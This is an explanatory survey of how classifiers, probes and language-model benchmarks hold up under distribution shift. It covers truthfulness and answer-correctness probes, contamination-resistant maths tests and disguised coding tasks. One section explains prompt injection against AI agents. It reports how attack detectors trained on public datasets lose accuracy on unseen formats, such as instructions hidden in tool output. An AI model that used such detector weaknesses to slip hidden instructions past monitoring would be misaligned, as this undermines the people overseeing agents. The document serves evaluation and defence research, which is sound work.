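Estimating shifted accuracy without labels isn't reliable yet, though it would save the cost of labeling. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most worked well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts.

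The trend line needs many models. Salaudeen and colleagues kept adding models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%, which took 610 models for Camelyon17 and 1,010 for another image benchmark. A rough line needs far fewer, and for ImageNet anyone can download trained classifiers. A company with a private task would have to train all its models itself, and the line would depend on which kinds it included.

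With a small budget, a tester can label a few shifted examples, add some to the training data and test on the rest. In the Camelyon17 experiment, adding a single slide from the test hospital raised accuracy by 12 points, though the slide held only about 6% of that hospital's patches and made up less than 2% of the enlarged training set. A rise like that shows that the shift caused part of the drop. If the score doesn't change, as in the similar experiment on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, that is weaker evidence that the shift is harmless.

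## Holding out whole datasets at increasing distance

With the Camelyon17 tumour data, the size of the drop depended on which hospital supplied the test slides. The choice of test data can matter even more for probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests probes that separate truth from falsehood, which all score above 0.95 AUROC on data like their training data. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also work on the other four. But a probe trained on one kind of lie scores about 0.28 on those five types, so it usually ranks false statements above true ones.

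Two other 2026 studies test more than one shift. One leaves out each of its datasets in turn, and the other keeps the test questions fixed and trains probes on data that are less and less like them.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in the emails, web pages or software output that an AI agent reads. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect prompt injection, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets and direct requests for harmful content. Most of the experiments use the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The 105,034 prompts come from 18 public datasets, and 47% are malicious. Fomin merged two datasets in which people try to get the same password out of a chatbot, which left 17 for testing.

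The study compares two procedures:

- **Cross-validation.** Shuffle all the prompts together and split them into five parts. Train on four parts and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set.
- **Leave-one-dataset-out testing.** Train on 16 datasets and test on the seventeenth, then repeat until each dataset has been the test set.

In cross-validation, the probe was tested on new prompts from the same datasets it was trained on, and its AUROC was 0.996. When whole datasets were left out of training, the AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the probe ranked 8.8% of malicious–benign pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%. For probes on three other language models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

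Six of the datasets have an official test set, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on each one with and without related prompts in training:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
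| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracies in each row come from different samples, so the small differences are uncertain, especially for deepset, whose test set has only 116 prompts. But a tester who used only one shifted set could have found almost no drop with SafeGuard or a 25-point drop with jayavibhav.

Which dataset is hardest also depends on the language model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, without training on any of them. A probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

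### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. A probe could learn that prompts formatted like Enron's are harmless and prompts formatted like Mosscap's are attacks, and this would raise its cross-validation score.

In Fomin's table of datasets, the single-class datasets supply 61% of the prompts. A classifier that recognised every dataset and always gave its more common label would be right on about 90% of all the prompts, even if it couldn't tell an attack from a harmless request. This shortcut wouldn't help it label prompts from an unfamiliar dataset.

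The activations do contain the information needed for this. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the main probe. It reached 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. Image datasets are easy to tell apart too. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a network identified which of three large image collections a new picture came from with 84.7% accuracy.

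The Enron result is what one would expect from a probe that relies on format. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails in the test set when other Enron emails were in its training data, and 17.4% when Enron was left out. The other datasets built from emails, LLMail and part of BIPIA, consist almost entirely of attacks, so the probe may have learned to associate emails with attacks.

To look for such shortcuts directly, Fomin measured how much the probe's weights depend on single datasets. Let w<sub>j</sub> be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on everything, and w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

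r<sub>j</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> ( w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / w<sub>j</sub> )

A retention near 1 means that no single dataset is responsible for the feature's weight. One feature that looked like a good sign of an attack kept only 3% of its weight without jayavibhav. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. This cut-off is arbitrary, and stricter or looser ones give counts from 7 to 28.

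Removing those 14 features changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carry much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The evidence shows that a probe could use dataset identity and that some of its weights depend on particular datasets, but it doesn't show how much of the 8.4-point drop results from these shortcuts.

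### Datasets that contain both classes

Recognising the dataset helps much less when the dataset contains both attacks and harmless prompts. Half of the jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so a classifier that only recognised the dataset would get 50% accuracy on it. If single-class datasets caused the whole gap, it should nearly disappear on mixed datasets.

It doesn't. On five mixed datasets, accuracy was on average 12.5 points lower when the dataset was absent from training, with a range from 3.4 to 22.2 points. Fomin left BIPIA out of this average because 95% of its prompts are malicious, which makes it almost single-class. Including it raises the gap to 41.1 points. (These are points of accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the 8.4-point drop in AUROC.)

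Repeated wording within a dataset could explain part of the remaining gap. A detector can learn this wording even when the dataset is balanced. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a detector with 100% accuracy on a random split of its data, where 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% in a test made up mostly of attack types absent from training. The builders of different datasets may also define an attack differently. This would be concept shift, and no probe could satisfy two contradictory definitions.

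Class balancing didn't close the gap either. Fomin weighted the examples so that malicious and benign prompts counted equally, first within each dataset and then overall, and accuracy on left-out datasets changed by at most 0.1 points. The second result is unsurprising, because the standard probe already balanced the two classes overall. Balancing within datasets can't help with single-class ones, because a dataset of only attacks has no benign prompts to weight more heavily, so its format still predicts the label perfectly.

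Six other remedies changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify datasets seem to help detect attacks too. Any method that simply removes information about the dataset will probably also remove some information about attacks.

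### What else changes when a dataset is left out

Leaving out a dataset can remove a whole type of attack. After the merger, Mosscap is the only dataset devoted to extracting passwords, so its 20-point drop reflects both a new source and a new kind of attack. But AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, so leaving out only one keeps that type of attack in training. When Fomin left out both, average accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only 1 point more than leaving out single datasets.

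The pooled AUROC compares scores from different probes. A single-class dataset contains no malicious–benign pairs, so Fomin had to combine the scores from all 17 tests, each of which used a different probe. Suppose one probe gives a harmless prompt 0.1 and an attack 0.4, while another gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Each probe ranks its own pair correctly, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the attack at 0.4 scores below the harmless prompt at 0.5. The five probes in cross-validation train on nearly identical data, so their scores should be more consistent.

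Uneven scores across datasets probably account for some of the drop, since the best threshold for flagging a prompt ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. They can't account for all of it, because AUROC within BIPIA, where one probe scored every prompt, was only 0.655.

Fomin also found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign, so some prompts from a held-out dataset can still appear in the training data. Removing the duplicates would probably make the drop larger.

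### Other detectors and a possible conflict of interest

Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. According to Fortune (2026), Zenity presents its monitoring of what agents do as an alternative to screening what users ask, so evidence that prompt classifiers generalise poorly could help its sales. However, the drop appears in classifiers that Fomin trained, the datasets are public and Fomin has released the code.

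*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a study from outside the company, found a similar problem in detectors that other people had built. (This Liu is not the padding experiments' author.) It compared 15 released detectors on BIPIA and on two tests made from the tool outputs that agents read, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo had a Kendall correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even between the two agent tests, the correlation was only 0.28. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless inputs, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

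PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which explains its success there. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those 53 and 55.8% of the ones absent from its training data. Training on the attack text did not help when the text appeared in a different form. Similarly, format mattered more than context for the evaluation-awareness probes, even after length matching. The best detector on both agent tests shared no data with either, but its developers had trained it on inputs that resembled an agent's.

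### Five training sets for the same test questions

Leave-one-dataset-out testing always trains on a broad mixture, which may contain close relatives of the test data. Stacey and colleagues include it as only the mildest of four shifts in ProbeDrift, their evaluation of probes that predict whether a language model's answer is right. They use six test sets. For each one, they train every probe five times, always on 1,800 examples. These are the training data when the test set is TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions:

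| Setting | Training data |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | 1,800 examples from TriviaQA |
| Leave one out | 200 from each of nine other datasets, both question answering and summarisation |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 from MedQUAD, a set of medical questions |
| Several datasets, other task | 600 from each of three summarisation datasets |
| One dataset, other task | 1,800 from SamSum, a set of summarised dialogues |

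The test questions stay the same throughout, so harder questions can't explain a drop. This is the test-to-test comparison that Koh and colleagues could not run for the WILDS datasets, and its baseline is a probe trained on a full-sized training set from the target. The training sets are also all the same size, so no probe can do better because it had more examples.

The score is the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR). The tester discards answers one by one, starting with those that the probe considers least reliable, and plots the average correctness of the answers that remain. With A as the area under this curve,

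PRR = (A<sub>probe</sub> − A<sub>random</sub>) / (A<sub>ideal</sub> − A<sub>random</sub>)

If discarding at random gives an area of 0.70, perfect discarding gives 0.90 and the probe gives 0.82, the PRR is 0.12/0.20, or 0.6. A negative score means the probe is worse than discarding at random.

Three of the methods illustrate the results. SAPLMA is a small neural network that reads activations from the language model's middle layer. Uhead reads the model's attention patterns and the probabilities it gave to each token. HUQ-SATMD combines the probability of the answer with a measure of how far its activations lie from those of good training answers. The baseline, maximum sequence probability (MSP), needs no training and simply trusts an answer more if the language model considered it more probable. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets with short answers (about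 two words) and three with long ones (about 38 words):

| Answers | Method | Same dataset | Leave one out | One, same task | Several, other task | One, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | SAPLMA | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short | Uhead | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Short | HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Short | MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
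| Long | SAPLMA | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long | Uhead | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Long | HUQ-SATMD | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Long | MSP | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

### Rankings that change with distance

On short answers, HUQ-SATMD ranks last of the three probes in-distribution, first in the leave-one-out test, and last again after training on one dataset of the same task. Someone who ran only the leave-one-out test would have concluded that HUQ-SATMD's performance doesn't drop under shift.

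The main results come from one random seed, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. For SAPLMA, averaged over three datasets, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.03 in the leave-one-out test and 0.05 after training on several datasets of the other task. Scores on single datasets vary more; on one of them, a version of SAPLMA that read the final layer scored −0.33 with the original seed and −0.02 on average over five seeds. HUQ-SATMD's fall from 0.59 to −0.14 is far too large to be noise, but SAPLMA's scores of 0.35 and 0.32 are effectively equal.

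In-distribution scores also poorly predicted which design choices would matter under shift. Reading the final layer instead of the middle one lowered SAPLMA's score on short answers from 0.63 to 0.54 in-distribution, but from 0.35 to −0.14 when SAPLMA was trained on several datasets of the other task. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also compared probe designs under matched conditions, and found that raw activations and attention features were hard to beat in-distribution, while compressed and structured features held up better under shift.

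MSP, the untrained baseline, scores 0.57 on short answers in every setting because it has no training data for the test questions to differ from. SAPLMA, which is trained, keeps about half of its in-distribution score on short answers in the furthest setting. Of the 11 trained methods in the study, only HUQ-SATMD beat MSP on short answers under any shift, by 0.02 in the leave-one-out test, and it uses the same probabilities as MSP. Anyone who expects unfamiliar questions with short answers would do as well or better without a probe.

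Stacey and colleagues used this result to design a method that relies more on MSP as an answer's activations get further from the training data. It scored 0.66 in-distribution, 0.61 in the leave-one-out test and 0.57 in the three further settings. The last figure equals the score of MSP alone, so the method is robust there mainly because it stops using the probe.

### Long answers and the choice of grader

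On long answers, every method in the table falls close to chance under every shift. This could mean probes learn nothing transferable about long answers, but the grading method matters at least as much. The scores above rely on AlignScore, a program that estimates whether an answer is factually consistent with a reference answer.

In a smaller experiment on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the researchers trained SAPLMA on correctness judgements by GPT-5 instead:

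| Grader used for testing | Same dataset | Leave one out | Several, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

Both rows use the same probes. Changing the grader lowered the in-distribution score by 0.77, more than any of the shifts did. GPT-5's grades may be easier for a probe to predict without being more accurate, and a probe trained on those grades has an advantage when GPT-5 also grades the test.

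As a check, one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers from each of three datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human preference and 0 is none, AlignScore got 0.84 on both short-answer datasets and 0.32 on news summaries, where GPT-5 got 0.52. AlignScore also gave low scores to PubMedQA answers that said only "yes" or "no". The near-zero results on long answers are therefore much weaker evidence against probes than the drops on short ones.

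### The near shifts in earlier papers

Before ProbeDrift, papers disagreed about whether these probes were robust. Stacey and colleagues reviewed 16 papers and found that no two used the same combination of shifted datasets. About half of those that tested robustness tried only one type of shift, and 46% left out a strong untrained baseline such as MSP. Stacey and colleagues also marked which settings in their own results were closest to each method's original evaluation, and found that earlier work favoured near shifts, where good results are easier to get.

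*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025), which introduced HUQ-SATMD, reported strong generalisation to new data based only on leave-one-out tests. Its best method under shift was the closely related HUQ-SATRMD. In ProbeDrift, HUQ-SATRMD scored 0.47 on short answers in the leave-one-out test and −0.08 after training on one dataset of the same task.

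The original claim had some basis. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained HUQ-SATRMD on summaries and free-form answers, then tested it on multiple-choice exam questions, where it scored 0.77 and MSP scored 0.41. They acknowledged that trained methods did significantly worse on new datasets, and advised care in using theirs outside its training domain. But their leave-one-out test couldn't show what would happen when the training data were less varied.

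Fomin's 0.912 is a near-shift result in the same sense, since each probe trained on 16 other datasets. As Fomin points out, whether it is too optimistic for real use depends on how closely real prompts resemble those datasets.

### An order that the scores don't follow

The researchers ordered the five settings by judgement, assuming that a new task is a bigger change than a new dataset. Scores do not fall steadily from the first setting to the last, though they should if the order measured distance. On short answers, SAPLMA did better after training on several summarisation datasets (0.35) than after training on one question-answering dataset (0.26). With Gemma-2-9B as the language model, one of the other hybrid methods scored 0.52 in the setting meant to be furthest and between 0.24 and 0.41 in the nearer shifted ones.

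The averages also hide large differences between test sets. These are SAPLMA's scores on the three short-answer datasets:

| Test set | Same dataset | Leave one out | One, same task | Several, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| CoQA | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Training on another task is worse than training on MedQUAD for TriviaQA, but far better for CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. So the average of 0.26 for MedQUAD doesn't describe either case well.

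Several features change at each step, as Stacey and colleagues acknowledge. Moving from the leave-one-out setting to MedQUAD cuts the training datasets from nine to one and narrows the topic to medicine. It also removes every short answer from the training data, because MedQUAD's answers are long. The two summarisation settings contain no short answers either. Part of the apparent effect of distance on short-answer questions could therefore come from a mismatch in answer length. Training on SciQ and testing on TriviaQA would help check this, since both have answers of about two words.

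But length can't be the whole explanation. PubMedQA and MedQUAD both contain medical questions with long answers, yet SAPLMA scored only 0.06 on PubMedQA when trained on MedQUAD, compared with 0.39 in-distribution. When GPT-5 graded the answers, training on MedQUAD gave 0.17, while training on dialogue summaries gave 0.37, about the same as training on PubMedQA itself. Datasets that are similar in topic, task and answer length can apparently still differ in ways that affect the probe's performance.

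The two summarisation settings give the cleanest comparison because the task is the same and only the variety of the training data changes. On short answers, SAPLMA scored 0.35 when trained on three datasets and 0.32 when trained on SamSum alone. Variety within a task seems to matter little here, but a different single dataset might change the result.

### Changing one feature at a time

A tester who wants to know which change does the damage has to separate the changes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, did this for probes that judge whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical exams, and had a language model rewrite each one in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They then trained probes on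 the textbook version and measured how far AUROC fell, on average over four language models, when one thing changed:

| Change | Drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New writing style | 0.10 |
| New dataset: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| New dataset: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

The first two rows are controlled changes, while a new dataset changes several things at once. The order of the middle rows is uncertain, because the drop for writing style ranges from 0.08 to 0.16 depending on how the researchers choose the probe's layer. But the drop on MedMCQA is larger than any of these figures, even though all three datasets contain four-option medical exam questions.

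The researchers tested whether format was the explanation by rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA's patient cases, with the answers unchanged. AUROC was 0.559 after the rewrite and 0.561 on the original questions, so matching the format recovered none of the lost performance.

Surface distance didn't predict the failures either. Questions from a patient forum differed more from MedQA than either exam dataset did, by every surface measure in the study. Probes on the two larger language models still scored 0.70 and 0.68 on the forum questions, while no probe scored above 0.60 on MedMCQA. The forum sample has only 84 questions, but its result is hard to reconcile with a steady fall in performance as distance increases.

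After ruling out style, specialty and question format, Mishra and colleagues suspect the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were written. They inferred this by elimination and didn't test it by varying the wrong answers.

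## Matched and harder versions of maths benchmarks for language models

Mishra and colleagues knew which exam questions their probes had been trained on, but they couldn't know this for the underlying language models, because most developers don't disclose their training data. A tester therefore can't say which questions are in-distribution for a language model, and the model may already have been trained on a public test and its answers. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets soon after release, which makes them hard to filter out of training data.

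Some models can recite parts of a test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes an experiment with MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed the text of more than half of the problems when given the first 60% of each, and 39% of the problems when given only the first 40%.

A high score on a maths benchmark may not carry over to new problems of the same kind. A tester can check this by writing problems that match the old ones as closely as possible, so that the main difference is that the model can't have seen the new ones.

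### Matching GSM8K by steps, answer size and human speed

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In one, students work out how many pages James writes in a year if he sends three-page letters to two friends twice a week. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a matching set that people wrote from scratch without help from language models. Recht and colleagues' rebuild of ImageNet was a major inspiration for the project.

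The team built the set in three stages:

1. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps. The requested numbers followed GSM8K's own distribution.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After a further audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems remained.
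3. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, so the team discarded problems until the two distributions agreed as closely as possible. This left 1,205.

The team then checked whether GSM1k matched GSM8K using tests they had not used to select the problems, which avoids the mistake behind ImageNetV2. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Other people picked out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

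These checks would miss a small difference in difficulty. With only 14 people, the difference in solving speed is uncertain by roughly 0.8 problems either way, so GSM1k could be somewhat harder or easier than GSM8K. The team also compared scores from models older than GSM8K, but GPT-2 XL solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, too few problems to show much about relative difficulty.

### Drops of up to 8 points

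The team tested about 60 models, each with two prompts. The first contained five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, and the second contained eight examples from elsewhere. These are some of the results in the paper's final version:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
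| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

For a model that solves about half the problems, the measured drop can be off by about 4 points either way by chance. A pattern across a model family is therefore better evidence than most results from single models. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had no clear drop.

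Mistral Large, the strongest Mistral model, was the only one without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind even if it has memorised the old ones. If so, a model that shows no drop may still have been trained on the test.

The prompt also affects the gap between the two benchmarks. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 3 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the first prompt, and 6.4 points lower with the second. Its GSM8K score was 18.7% with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, so the first was a poor measure of its ability. Answer format also lowered some scores. When people rather than a program graded Claude 3 Opus's answers, its scores rose to 95.5% on GSM8K and 95.2% on GSM1k.

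### How well memorisation explains the drops

A model that has memorised GSM8K should find its text unusually predictable. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to GSM8K's test problems:

(1/c) × Σ log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the i-th token and c is the number of characters. Models that found the text more predictable tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the *squared* correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6.)

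The link between the predictability of GSM8K's text and the size of a model's drop is fairly weak, and several models don't fit it. The text was relatively unpredictable for Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops. It was highly predictable for the Llemma models, which had almost no drop, although their public training data contain a few GSM8K problems. Training on many similar problems could also make the text predictable, even if none of the test questions were in the training data.

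Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorisation is only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on data that resemble GSM8K or chosen the version of a model that scored best on it, which would create an adaptivity gap even if no questions had leaked. Braun (2026) adds in *Excess Separability* that GSM1k may be harder than GSM8K in some way that nobody matched.

One result is weak evidence for this last possibility. Pythia-12B was trained on text collected before GSM8K circulated widely, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test, yet with the second prompt its score was more than a third lower on GSM1k (3.0%) than on GSM8K (4.9%). However, chance could explain a difference between two scores this low.

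### GSM1k after 2024

GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest. Scale AI, which made the dataset, has labelled its *Math* leaderboard "deprecated" since January 2025. The top score listed there is 96.6%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company had promised to publish the problems by June 2025, and its *gsm1k* page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face now holds the test files, so newer models could have trained on GSM1k as well.

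Many other benchmarks are also saturated, meaning that they no longer reliably separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated. Keeping the test data private seemed to make little difference to saturation, though this comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The result is still plausible, since private data can prevent memorisation but doesn't stop models from getting better at arithmetic.

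### Changing the problem or changing the method

A new problem can look almost the same as an old one and still need a different solution. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested this with 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each, changing as little text as possible and making sure that the answer changed:

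- **MATH-P-Simple** keeps the method. Most of these variants only change the numbers.
- **MATH-P-Hard** makes a small change that defeats the original method, so the solver needs a different and harder one.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three are sitting together is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and third presenters must each sit next to the second. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

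These are the scores of some of the 18 models, without access to tools such as a code interpreter:

| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| Average of all 18 | 54.0% | 51.5% | 34.1% |

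The average drop is 2.5 points when the method stays the same and 19.9 points when it changes. (The paper's headline drop of 16.49 points for o1-mini compares the two variants with each other. From the original problems, its drop is 15.8 points.)

Surface similarity barely distinguishes same-method variants from new-method ones. Huang and colleagues used an embedding model to search for the original of each variant among all 279 problems. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right original always comes first, was 0.995 for the same-method variants and 0.986 for the new-method ones. A tester who matched problems by text similarity, or by length and topic, would accept both kinds as good matches. To match the reasoning as well, someone has to work through the solutions.

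### Why the new-method problems lower scores

About three-fifths of the original problems came from MATH's training set, which developers may train on, and the rest came from its test set. Comparing the two groups is a way to look for memorisation of particular problems. On the same-method variants, scores fell by an average of 4.2 points for training problems and 0.1 points for test problems. The clearest case is MetaMath-13B, which solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of their same-method variants. For test problems, it scored slightly higher on the variants than on the originals.

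The average score fell by another 17 points on training problems and 18 on test problems between the same-method and new-method variants. If memorisation of training problems were the main cause of this larger drop, scores should have fallen more on training problems than on test problems. The result suggests that something else caused most of the drop, although the test problems are also public, so some models may have memorised both kinds.

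The models' scores fall partly because the new problems are harder, as Huang and colleagues intended. They give no human scores for the two variants, so it is unclear how far a person's score would fall.

They also identify a subtler kind of memorisation, in which a model applies a learned method without checking that it still fits. They read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all on hard variants of problems that the model could solve in an easier form. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation. With such small samples, the true shares could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower.

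An experiment with worked examples supports their interpretation. When the prompt included the original problem and its solution, nearly all the models did better on the same-method variants. On the new-method variants, the example helped with some problems and misled the models on others, so most models had a net gain of less than 5 points.

### Disguising code that a model may remember

Similar doubts apply to coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit programs. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects, and an agent succeeds on a task if its changes pass the project's tests. The projects, reports and fixes are online.

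Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised these projects in four ways without changing what the code does. They reworded the report, replaced the project's own names, reordered definitions within files and rewrote the code around the bug. Renaming could turn a class called `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite` wherever it appears, and a translator converted the agent's commands back to the original names. After reordering or rewriting code, the researchers ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

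The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved:

| Model | Original | Report reworded | Names replaced | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. Rewording the report had little or no effect, while replacing the names lowered the score of each of the other models by 6 to 7 points. Someone who only reworded the reports might have concluded that familiarity with the projects made no difference.

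New names could also make a task harder for an engineer who had never seen the project, because names carry meaning. Such an engineer would probably find `QuerySet` more helpful than `LedgerSuite`. To check whether renaming had this effect, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that people had created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of the tasks both with and without the disguise.

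This is the right control, but it is too small to be conclusive. A score of 17.27% is 19 tasks out of 110. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini failed about a quarter of the tasks it had previously solved once they were disguised. A similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The action counts are more informative. With the disguise, the model took 76% more actions on the old tasks and only 8% more on the new ones, which suggests that it had relied on familiarity with the old projects.

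According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI responded to such leaks by no longer reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic excluded problems with signs of memorisation from its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of another coding benchmark, stops agents from looking up fixes during the test. Frontier models now solve almost all of its tasks, but its public projects and fixes are older than the models, so it is unclear from the score how much the models remember.

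### Separating memorisation, wording and difficulty

A drop on a changed test could come from memorisation, sensitivity to wording or harder problems. The most useful control is to make the same change to problems that the model can't have seen. Suppose a model gets these scores:

| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Public problems | 80% | 68% |
| Problems written after training | 70% | 66% |

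Rewording lowers the model's score by 12 points on the public problems and by 4 points on the new ones. The model had no memory of the new problems, so the 4-point drop must come from sensitivity to wording or from rewriting that made the problems harder. A human baseline, like the one for the SQuAD test sets, can help tell which. The other 8 points of the drop on the public problems are an estimate of what the model gained by remembering their exact text.

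This comparison assumes that, without memorisation, rewording would affect scores on the public and new problems equally. The two sets don't have to be equally hard, so they need less exact matching than in GSM1k, where any difference in difficulty becomes part of the measured drop. The assumption can still fail when scores on one set are close to 0% or 100%, as may have happened with the 110 coding tasks.

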